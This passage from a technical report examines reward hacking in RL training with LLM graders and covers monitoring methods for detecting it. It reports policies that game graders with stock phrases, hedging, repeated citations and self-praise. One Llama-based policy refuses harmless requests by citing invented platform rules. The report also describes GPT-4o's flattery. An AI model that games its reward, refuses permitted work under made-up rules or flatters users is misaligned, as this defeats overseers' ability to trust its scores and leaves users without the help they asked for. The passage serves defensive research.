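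The policy exploited the bias in six of them. Wang and colleagues counted exploitation as starting at the first step where two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. The last column below gives the trained model's test result on the same task, with the result of training without a planted bias in brackets.

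| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 (47.4) |
| Health | Words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 (47.4) |
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 (47.4) |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 (33.3) |
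| Instructions | Tone | – | Never | – |
| Health | Layout | – | Never | – |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature is in good answers and in the rest during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. Self-praise had a ratio of about 0.5, so the odds of finding it in a good answer were half those in a poor one, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary learning makes good answers more common, along with whatever features they contain. The policy therefore receives the bonus early and often for a feature that comes with good answers, but when a feature comes with poor answers, the bonus must first outweigh their lower clean scores.

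Within each task, the order of the starting steps matches the order of the odds ratios exactly. Across tasks there is an exception, because the run with the highest ratio (1.09) started third. Six runs can show little more than a tendency, but the pattern also held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.

GRPO can only reinforce what the policy already writes occasionally. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited features were too rare in their tasks for the policy to come across them, and that longer training might have changed this.

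Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The exception was the layout, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers, regardless of the size of the bonus. The layout was also the hardest feature for Qwen3-4B, which produced it 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other three.

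Self-praise took longer to appear than any other bias and did the most damage. Both self-praise runs ended well below the untrained model, which scored 42.8 on the health test and 31.7 on the instruction test. A run that looks clean at step 400 may therefore still develop its worst problem later. Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model compares chat answers, would not have revealed the damage. The self-praising model from the instruction runs scored 10.5 on it, and the cleanly trained one scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues think the grader in that test may share the planted preference for self-praise.

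The planted bonus of 0.5 looks large compared with the biases of real graders. In Xu, Li and colleagues' tests, a claim of careful revision raised a small model's scores by only about 0.09 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the scale had only three levels, so a minority of answers must have received a bonus of at least 0.5. Unlike the planted bias, which raised the score every time, a real bias raises it only sometimes, which should delay exploitation but not prevent it.

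### The same habits without planting

Similar habits have appeared in training runs where nobody planted anything. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained on written criteria increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had asked for. The grader could still give these answers high scores. By step 600, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups. In those groups, any other reward, such as a length penalty, would alone determine the advantages.

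Answers can grow longer under a strong grader. *RLAR* (2026) found that models trained with GPT-5 as the grader wrote answers 30% longer than models trained partly on fixed rules. Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no preference for length in 21 untrained comparisons. A preference too weak to show in a test of finished answers may add up over thousands of groups. Alternatively, the fixed rules may have kept the other models' answers short.

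Policies trained against weak graders tend to learn cruder tricks. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy graded by a three-billion-parameter model learned to write overlong replies full of repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. Some replies listed several alternatives in parentheses, as if to let the grader pick one. Filtering stopped a few of the simpler tricks, but adding a reward based on length led to new ones. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had not used for training because of its cost.

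*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports the clearest example of a stock phrase, from an experiment on training models to be truthful. Nearly every answer from its smallest Qwen model opened with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then "However". The model was rewarded for the phrase whatever came after it, so it used the phrase in false answers and in many true ones.

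### Weak and strong graders

These cases don't show how much of a rising score is false. Mahmoud and colleagues measured that by comparing the training grader with a reference panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps they listed the criteria that the training grader had just begun to accept, and asked how many of them the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

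A credit counted as false only if all three panel members rejected it, so the rate is a cautious estimate. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the training graders were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B.

| Subject | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

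By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the policy's new reward was for things that none of the three panel members found in its answers. This share rose in the same way in medicine for two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The gap between the two graders was much smaller before training. On medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of verdicts and the strong one on 92%, and the weak grader gave about twice as many false credits. During training, it gave roughly seven times as many as the strong one. A test on finished answers can therefore badly understate the difference between two graders, because training pushes the policy toward answers that the grader wrongly credits, while the test includes such answers only by chance.

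Part of the rise may come from how the rate counts credits. A criterion that the grader accepts, rejects and accepts again counts as newly credited each time it is accepted. As real learning slows, such inconsistent verdicts make up more of the new credits, and a weak grader's inconsistent verdicts are more often wrong. But the policy trained with the weak grader also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the last checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so chance differences between runs could affect the exact figures.

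They also sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. These proportions were nearly the same for both graders and hardly changed during training. The most common cause is a concern for anyone using the legal style criteria, because the top score requires a response to be formal, neutral and objective. A grader would make the same mistake if it gave that score based on formality alone.

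### When correct grading rewards worse answers

Even if a grader never misapplied the criteria, training against it could produce answers that judges like less when they judge without the criteria. After the medical run with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them.

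The criteria explain much of this reversal. About 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9% was for errors and faults it should avoid. This imbalance is natural, because an expert can list the facts that belong in an answer but can't list every way it could be misleading or long-winded. During training, the share of criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things to avoid.

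The model's answers grew longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. A boilerplate disclaimer satisfied a criterion that asked for a safety warning. On a seven-point scale, judges that were given no criteria rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

Those judges are also language models, and their bias against long answers may explain some of the reversal, but it can't easily explain the factual errors. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their explanation as a correlation because they did not retrain the policy with rebalanced criteria. Using the stronger grader cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science.

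The lower two levels of Hu and colleagues' legal style criteria describe only what a response should avoid: informality and subjective or emotional language. Unlike criteria about what to include, which encourage a policy to add material, these encourage it to leave material out. The safest response under these descriptions contains nothing that any reader could call subjective, and in a legal answer that could exclude many of the judgements a court has to make.

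### Citing the same statute again

Hu and colleagues tested whether their legal model exploited a reward for authentic citations, which does not measure style. The reward is the share of statute citations in the reasoning trace that match a real provision. A program checks each citation against a database, so the match doesn't depend on a grader's judgment. The researchers trained one version of the model with ordinary GRPO and kept this reward on throughout, alongside the primary rewards.

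| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citation reward | 0.542 | 0.934 |
| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 |
| Mentions of each correct and relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 |
| Task score for applying statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 |

The policy had learned to raise its score by repeating real citations. Suppose an answer cites three statutes, one of them false, and so scores 0.67. If it cites one of the real statutes nine more times, 11 of its 12 citations are real and it scores 0.92, even though it still contains the false citation.

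By a rough estimate from the averages, repetition could explain nearly nine tenths of the rise in reward. At the start, about 1.5 of the 3.2 citations in an answer were false. If all of those had stayed while the total rose to 12.5, the reward would have reached about 0.88. A real drop in false citations would explain the rest of the rise, but that drop barely affected the task score.

A style score has no such fraction in its formula, but padding would work the same way if the grader judged "minor" lapses in proportion to the length of the response. The limit of one lapse per page in the rewritten criteria prevents this only if the grader checks each page separately instead of averaging over the whole response. Hu and colleagues ran their diagnostic only for the citation reward, so nobody knows whether the policy also exploited the style reward.

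### Answers that persuade other graders

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that a policy can learn to mislead graders it never trained with. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared graders that reason before scoring with graders that score immediately. They trained both kinds on the verdicts of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which later served as the reference grader for the finished policies.

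Every policy trained with a non-reasoning grader followed the familiar pattern. Its own grader gave it near-perfect scores, while its scores from the reference grader eventually fell. A larger grader delayed the fall, but neither detailed criteria nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented it. The reasoning graders seemed to solve the problem, because policies trained with them also earned increasingly high scores from the reference grader. The two kinds of grader had differed only slightly in tests on finished answers.

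When the researchers read the answers, they found that one of the best-scoring policies, based on Llama 3.1, was refusing harmless requests. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform rules forbade such writing, announced the end of its response, praised its own refusal, and quoted an invented rule banning what the user had asked for. It did this consistently in the 100 answers they checked. The reference grader rewarded the trick even when the grading prompt warned against it. The policy also won about 90% of its comparisons in a creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1.

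A refusal like this one is polite and unemotional and takes nobody's side, so it could also get a 1 for style. If the style reward is added to the task reward at full weight, a refusal that scores 0 on the task and 1 on style totals 1.0. An honest attempt that scores 0.4 on the task and 0.5 on style, because of one emotional aside, totals only 0.9.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model solve school mathematics problems, grade its own solutions without a reference answer, and train on its verdicts. The share of solutions it passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20. Graders from other model families also accepted more of the wrong solutions than before. Even when three graders from different families all had to accept a solution, 55% of the wrong ones passed. These solutions had become shorter and tidier, so padding does not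 explain the result. The inflation disappeared in a control run that rewarded correct answers directly.

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by having the model answer with little reasoning. The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, and when the model reasoned normally and got 84% right, the gap was only 0.09. The same limit applies to a style score. If only a few answers have faults in formality, the formality score can't rise falsely by much. The balance score may be able to rise falsely by far more, because faults in balance are harder to see and could be much more common.

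Formality is also harder to fake than mathematical correctness. A wrong solution can look right, but a text that looks formal to a careful reader usually is formal, because formality lies largely in the wording. The same is true of neutral wording. But balance depends on facts outside the text, so a one-sided answer can look balanced.

### Style rewards in released models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a style reward that went wrong. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward for that playful manner. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as other responses.

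To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. GRPO also compares answers to the same problem within each group, so it would reinforce such a preference. OpenAI did not explain how it calculated the reward, so it is unclear whether the reward came from a prompted grader.

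OpenAI rewarded the habit only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that prompt. Some of the model's outputs then became training examples for later models, which strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also increased.

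A legal model's habits could spread in the same way. If developers reward formality only in draft judgments, the rewarded phrases may also turn up in letters to clients. Grading texts one at a time can also miss a fault like the goblins. A single goblin in an answer is harmless, and OpenAI even calls it charming. It becomes a fault only when thousands of answers contain one, and a grader can't detect that repetition from a single answer.

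In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

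In this case, an auxiliary reward that seemed helpful shifted the tone of a whole model. Developers take the same risk when they add a style score to a legal reward. The ratings came from people, so the case is not evidence about bias in model graders.

### What a formality and neutrality score would encourage

The four habits in this table are predictions, because none of these experiments rewarded formality and only one project described below rewarded something close to neutrality. The examples are invented and continue the case of the withheld rent.

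| Habit | Example |
|---|---|
| Stock phrases | "Having regard to all the circumstances and the applicable provisions, the tenant reported the defect on 4 January." |
| Needless hedging | "It would appear that the tenant may have reported the defect on 4 January." |
| Omitted conclusion | "Different views are possible as to the appropriate reduction in rent." |
| Slanted selection | "The tenant withheld rent for three months. The landlord arranged and paid for a repair on 2 March." |

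All four examples are formal and unemotional, and none states an opinion, so each could get a 1 under Hu and colleagues' descriptions.

A policy trained against a style grader is most likely to exploit it with stock phrases. In the cases of the planted words, the "Unfortunately" openings and the goblins, policies settled on expressions that a reward happened to favour. A system that only rewrites prompts can do the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that revised prompts to raise a grader's score. The program found that the grader gave great weight to certain keywords, then changed the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of them.

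In a legal model, phrases such as "having regard to" are probably more common in formal answers than in casual ones, so Wang and colleagues' findings suggest that the policy should exploit them early. It should start declaring its impartiality later, if such declarations are rare in good answers at first. This order is a guess based on six runs on other tasks.

Hedging needs a different explanation, because a plain statement of fact can also get full marks. Hedging raises the reward only if plain statements sometimes lose marks. "The landlord's delay was unreasonable" may be a finding under the legal test that the court has to apply, but a grader could easily mistake it for a subjective remark. Suppose 10% of answers that state this finding plainly score 0.5, compared with 4% of answers that hedge it, and the rest score 1. The average scores differ by only 0.03. But GRPO strongly discourages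 an answer that scores 0.5 when every other answer in its group scores 1, and plain answers score 0.5 two and a half times as often as hedged ones.

Some evidence for this comes from politics. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained Qwen3-14B to treat left-wing and right-wing topics alike. Their grader rated each answer from 1 to 5, where 3 meant balanced and earned the highest reward. They report that rewarding balanced tone alone pushes a model towards hedging, refusing and presenting both sides without answering the question, so they multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, which is very low for noncommittal answers.

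With that protection and separate training for helpfulness, the model's score for even treatment rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, as measured by a grader that wasn't used in training. These figures are for the combined method, so they don't show how bad the hedging would have become under the balance reward alone. The legal model's style reward is not multiplied by a helpfulness score.

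Omitting the conclusion is the extreme form of hedging. Something like it happened in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, where most responses no longer gave a yes or no, though this was partly due to a length limit. Hu and colleagues' primary rewards should discourage this in the final answer, because they depend on results such as the charge or the amount to be paid. The reasoning trace, which is about four times as long, is less protected. A policy could therefore keep its verdict but drop the findings that lead to it, such as whose evidence is more credible and whether the delay was reasonable.

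The last prediction is that slant could move from the wording of an answer into its choice of facts. This is the most serious prediction and the one with the least direct support. Phan and colleagues show how slanted neutral-sounding prose can be. A model can attach caveats to one side only, demand stronger evidence from one side, or mention a speech's good reception before its controversial claims instead of after them. Each choice is defensible by itself, and the pattern shows only when someone compares many answers. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of how models report the news, the experts' rules for detecting a political lean also include omissions and an uneven burden of proof. Both works show that slant can lie in selection, but neither shows that training on a neutrality score moves it there.

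A style reward doesn't itself encourage slant. But if the policy leans towards landlords for some other reason, such as a pattern in its training cases, training on the reward removes the loaded words but not the lean. The neutrality score rises, and readers find the answers harder to distrust.

In some cases the reward could create a new slant. Suppose the tenant's baby went to hospital because the flat was so cold. "The infant was admitted with hypothermia on 20 February" is a neutral statement of a material fact, but it is distressing to read, and a grader may give 0.5 slightly more often to answers that include it. Training would then favour answers that omit this fact. This would disadvantage whichever party has the more painful facts, often the victim in a criminal case.

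## Noticing exploitation before and during training

A style reward tends to rise during training whether or not the writing improves. If the average score goes from 0.90 to 0.98, the policy may have dropped its emotional asides, or it may have found wording that the grader overrates. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training grader's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, even in the two runs with a weak grader, where the reference panel's reward peaked around the middle of training. Anyone watching only the training reward would have had no reason to stop those two runs early. Developers need evidence from outside the reward, and they can collect some of it before training starts.

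### Predicting which weakness comes first

Testing a grader for bias reveals what it wrongly rewards, but a policy can exploit a weakness only if it sometimes writes the text in question. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in a measure they call exposure, the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

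Here *N* is the number of answers per step, *p* is the share of the policy's answers that show a certain pattern, and *a* is the share of those that the grader wrongly accepts.

Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using one of seven graders as the only reward. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that such graders sometimes accept, such as stray punctuation or a bare assertion that the answer is right. The untrained model almost never wrote these (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with each pattern. They rotated these shares across three versions of the model so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how often the graders accepted it.

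The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, but that pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six runs and the highest frequency in only two. A grader's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. Of two related graders, the policy exploited the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one of three.

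Lyu and colleagues tested the formula in six more runs with only two patterns each. In one, the policy boasted of being correct in 2.13% of its answers, and the grader accepted 61% of those. It made an empty promise of a proof in 0.59% of its answers, and the grader accepted 90% of those. With 256 answers per step, the exposures were 3.3 for the boast and 1.4 for the promise. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would exploit the boast first, at about step 82 and probably between steps 44 and 153. It did so at step 60. All six predictions named the right pattern and gave a range that included the actual step.

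Exposure describes only the start of a run. In six runs, the policy later exploited another pattern that the grader accepted more often than the first. Developers should therefore measure exposure again as the policy changes.

The experiment also differs greatly from grading legal style. The policy was small, the graders had reference answers, and the researchers planted the patterns because natural ones were too rare to matter within 300 steps. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where a false reward is often one of the few rewards in its group and so gets a large advantage. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

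A style grader that gives 83% of answers a 1 resembles the easy case, because one more false 1 earns little. A wrong deduction costs much more, up to −2.65 in a group of eight. An audit of a style grader should therefore also count features that lose marks unfairly, which Lyu and colleagues did not need to do. With invented rates and 512 answers per step, it might look like this:

| Feature | Share of answers | Effect on the score | Wrong changes per step |
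|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of impartiality | 0.2% | Raises 13.5% of them | 0.1 |
| Stock phrase | 10% | Raises 4% of them | 2 |
| Finding stated without hedging | 60% | Lowers 6% of them | 18 |

The audit ranks the declaration last, although a test of the grader alone would rank it as the worst problem. The audit also suggests that the policy will learn to hedge its findings. Developers can fill in such a table by sampling answers from the starting policy and editing one feature at a time. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of what one run generates.

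Predicting when exploitation will become dominant in a full-sized run is harder. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) fits a simulator to a handful of smaller training runs and uses it to predict the timing under other settings. For coding tasks, the predicted median step was off by 11.3%. The initial rate of exploitation did not determine the timing by itself, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that frequency alone is a weak predictor. The simulator requires earlier runs in which exploitation happened and a reliable way to detect it, which a team training its first style reward doesn't have.

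### The exploitation rate

During training, a team can track the exploitation rate, the share of the grader's new credits that every member of a reference panel rejects. Mahmoud and colleagues measured it every 25 steps on 300 test prompts.

A three-level score fits this measure if it is split into two yes-or-no criteria of equal weight: "scores at least 0.5" and "scores 1". An answer that rises from 0 to 1 then earns two new credits. Here are four invented prompts with a panel of three graders:

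| Prompt | Training grader, before and now | Panel's scores now | New credits | Rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Theft | 0 → 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Divorce | 0.5 → 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Planning | 1 → 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The whole panel rejects two of the four new credits, so the rate is 50%. The divorce credit doesn't count as rejected because one lenient panel member accepts it. The rate leaves out the planning answer because its false 1 isn't new. A team should therefore also track the share of all 1s that the panel rejects.

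With three panel members, 300 prompts require 900 gradings per check. If training uses 512 gradings per step, those 900 equal about 7% of the 12,800 made in 25 steps, though each panel grading probably costs more. The small number of new credits is a bigger problem. When most style scores are already 1, perhaps 15 answers will rise between two checkpoints. If the panel rejects five of them, the rejection rate is 33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 62%. Some of the 15 will also have risen by chance, and grading the same answers twice shows how many to expect.

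The panel's reliability is limited too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared graders with medical and scientific experts, the three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro F1. The strong training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so this test gives no reason to trust the panel more when the two disagree. The weak grader scored 76.3 and 74.5. The test answers came from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained to score well with a grader. In Zhou's experiment, most of such a policy's wrong solutions got past three graders from different families. If even one panel member overrates the same stock phrase as the training grader, the exploitation rate will not show it.

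### The policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no other grader, the self-internalization gap. It measures how differently the policy writes when it can see the criteria. At each checkpoint the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the criteria in its instructions. A program then calculates how probable those answers are for the same policy with and without the criteria:

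$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\,\ell(y \mid \text{prompt}) - \ell(y \mid \text{prompt and criteria})\,\big]$$

Here *y* is an answer and *ℓ* is the average logarithm of the probability of its tokens. Suppose *ℓ* is −0.85 without the criteria and −0.60 with them. The gap is −0.25, so the policy gives a typical token about 78% as much probability when it can't see the criteria. A gap closer to zero means the policy has learned to write as if it could see the criteria.

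In all four main runs, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. With both weak graders, it stopped closing around the middle of training. A team could therefore stop training when the gap stops closing. The correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was also high, between 0.91 and 0.97, but this is weaker evidence because any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly.

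Stopping early improved the panel reward only slightly. In tests with policies of three sizes, the checkpoint with the best gap scored at most 0.13% below the highest panel reward, while the checkpoint with the best training reward scored between 0.45% and 1.81% below it.

The gap could also narrow because the policy gets worse at following the criteria even when they are in its instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues ruled this out for the runs with a weak grader by having the panel score the answers written with those instructions. The scores stayed high throughout. The untrained model did better with the criteria in its instructions than any trained checkpoint did without them, so developers should try asking for the style they want before they train for it.

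This check may be less useful for style. The medical and scientific criteria listed facts specific to each question, which the policy couldn't predict. The three style descriptions are the same for every prompt, and a model that already writes formally may start with a gap near zero.

A more basic limitation is that neither the exploitation rate nor the gap tests whether the criteria themselves are good. In the medical run with the strong grader, the exploitation rate showed no upward trend and the gap kept narrowing until the end, but judges who did not see the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers.

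### An agent that reads the training log

A team that suspects exploitation needs to know when the exploitation began so that it can find a clean checkpoint. Wang and colleagues built an agent to do this, using a language model that can read samples from the training log and run its own calculations. The agent has access to each answer's prompt, training step, score and criteria, but not to the clean score or the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, and counts how often that shortcut appears at different steps to narrow down when it spread.

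The researchers tested it on their six runs with planted biases. The range after each reference step shows how far that step moves when the thresholds for exploitation change.

| Planted bias | Reference step (range) | Agent's step |
|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Health, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
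| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The agent's dates were off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the layout run, where exploitation spread gradually. Four of the six dates fell within the range, and the other two were five and six steps early. Simpler monitors, which checked 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing them, missed exploitation in three of the six runs. The agent cost about five cents per run.

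The agent was less reliable at identifying the cause. In the health run that rewarded certain words, it named growing length as the cause, although its evidence included the rewarded phrase. A person should therefore read the evidence before changing the reward. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also read complete logs after training, when the shortcut was already common, and may do worse on a run in progress.

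A team can follow the same method by hand. The main mistake to avoid is comparing only the first and last checkpoints. An exploratory version of the agent did this and dated one shortcut to step 631 instead of step 116, because the shortcut was widespread by the last checkpoint.

### Cheap checks for style

Many style problems show up in simple counts, which a program can make on every training answer without further grading. The most useful is a list of the phrases whose frequency has grown most since training began. It should cover all phrases, because developers can't predict every habit a model will develop. When ChatGPT began mentioning goblins more often, no evaluation score collapsed and no training metric spiked. OpenAI counted the word only after users had complained about the model's tone and a safety researcher had asked for "goblin" to be included. Someone still has to read the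 examples, because a flagged word may be used appropriately, as most of ChatGPT's mentions of frogs were. A phrase may also become more common in a legal model because the training questions have changed, so developers should count phrases in answers to a fixed set of prompts.

Hedges vary in wording, so they need a separate count. It should focus on hedges in findings, because some legal conclusions are uncertain and warrant hedging. Length is even easier to track, and tracking it would have revealed the padding in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment. Neither measure will show whether the choice of facts is slanted.

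The spread of scores matters as well as the average, because the policy learns little from the style reward once nearly all answers score 1. A sudden jump in the share of 1s is worth checking for exploitation, although a change in the model behind the grader could also cause it.

Developers should plot the task score alongside the style score, using questions kept out of training. Sahoo and Shenk's model answered 50% of 84 such questions correctly at step 15 and 33% at step 45, less than a tenth of the way through the run, while its reward rose. They also tracked the correlation between the two scores over a moving window, but it stayed near zero for most of training and gave no clear warning. A low correlation is not a bad sign for a style reward, because style and legal accuracy can vary independently.

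A check must also not depend on the features being rewarded. Sahoo and Shenk designed a separate score to detect text that merely looked lawyerly, but like their reward, it relied on citations, legal terms and length. Training raised this score from 0.84 to 0.98, where it could hardly distinguish between answers. Hu and colleagues' development score avoids this problem because it measures performance on legal tasks. It would detect a style reward that worsened performance on those tasks, but not a habit that made the prose worse without changing the verdict.

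Human readers can notice problems that nobody thought to count. They should read answers that scored 1, drawn from early and late checkpoints and shuffled so that the readers don't know which checkpoint each came from. Wang and colleagues had five people label 120 answers this way, marking a known shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant, and agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897). But these readers knew what to look for, and unexpected faults are harder to name. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made the model flattering, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its evaluations and user tests looked good, and later said this was the wrong decision.

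Fifty legal responses of 4,800 tokens each come to 240,000 tokens, longer than most novels, so a team has time to read that many at only a few checkpoints.

### A training log with a hidden problem

In this invented log, a legal model trains with a style reward for 400 steps. The exploitation rate uses the same three style descriptions as the reward. At three checkpoints, lawyers who haven't seen the criteria read 50 answers that scored 1 and say whether they would accept each as a draft.

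| Measure | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average style score | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Answers scoring 1 / 0.5 / 0 (%) | 83 / 14 / 3 | 86 / 12 / 2 | 89 / 10 / 1 | 94 / 6 / 0 | 96 / 4 / 0 |
| Average length (tokens) | 4,800 | 4,780 | 4,850 | 4,900 | 4,930 |
| "Having regard to" per answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Hedged findings (%) | 21 | 20 | 23 | 41 | 58 |
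| Task score | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.773 | 0.772 |
| Exploitation rate (%) | – | 20 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| Drafts the lawyers reject | 3 of 50 | – | 4 of 50 | – | 19 of 50 |

Up to step 200, the improvement looks real. Fewer answers lose marks, the counts barely change, and the lawyers are as satisfied as before. Between steps 200 and 300, the stock phrase becomes five times as common and hedged findings nearly double, while the style score rises faster than at any earlier point. At step 400, the lawyers reject 19 of the 50 drafts, mostly because they can't tell what the court is supposed to have found.

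Several rows don't reveal the exploitation. Length hardly changes because the stock phrase and the hedges are short, and the task score is steady because the verdicts are still right. The exploitation rate also barely changes, because the panel applies the same descriptions as the training grader, and a hedged finding is formal, neutral and objective by those descriptions.

To find out whether the reward caused the change, the team can compare answers to the same prompt, as OpenAI did with the goblins. Suppose 200 groups from steps 200 to 300 contain both hedged and plain answers. The hedged answers have the higher average style score in 64 groups and the lower in 22, and the rest are tied. A split this uneven is very unlikely to be chance, but hedged answers might also be more formal in other ways. The team should rewrite some hedged answers to state their findings plainly, then grade them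 again. If the scores fall, the grader is penalising plain findings. Counting hedges at every tenth step between 200 and 300 would show when hedging began to spread.

The answers could still be slanted in ways the log doesn't show. A lawyer who reads only the answer about the withheld rent can't know that it leaves out the tenant's two reports. If the team gives the lawyers the case files for 20 accepted answers and asks what is missing, the lawyers may find that some of the clearest drafts include only the landlord's side.

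## Limiting exploitation of the grader

If a team finds that its model has learned to hedge and use stock phrases, it can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but training on the same reward will probably produce the same habits again. To prevent that, the team has to change the reward, the grader or the training method, or stop using a style reward.

### Retiring the reward

Hu and colleagues limit how long each auxiliary reward stays on. The primary rewards are always active, while the six auxiliary rewards take turns in a fixed order, with style fourth. Every 100 training steps, a program tests the policy on a development set of legal questions kept out of training. It records *B*, the best score since the current reward became active, and calculates how much *B* has risen over the last four evaluations:

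$$G_t = B_t - B_{t-4}$$

If this gain is below 0.0005, the program permanently drops the reward and restores the model, the optimizer's settings and the step counter from the best checkpoint saved during that reward's turn. It then moves on to the next reward. After the sixth, training continues with the primary rewards alone.

Here is an invented trace for the style reward:

| Step | Development score | Best so far | Gain over four evaluations | Decision |
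|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.7700 | 0.7700 | – | Start |
| 1,000 | 0.7712 | 0.7712 | – | Keep |
| 1,100 | 0.7709 | 0.7712 | – | Keep |
| 1,200 | 0.7721 | 0.7721 | – | Keep |
| 1,300 | 0.7718 | 0.7721 | 0.0021 | Keep |
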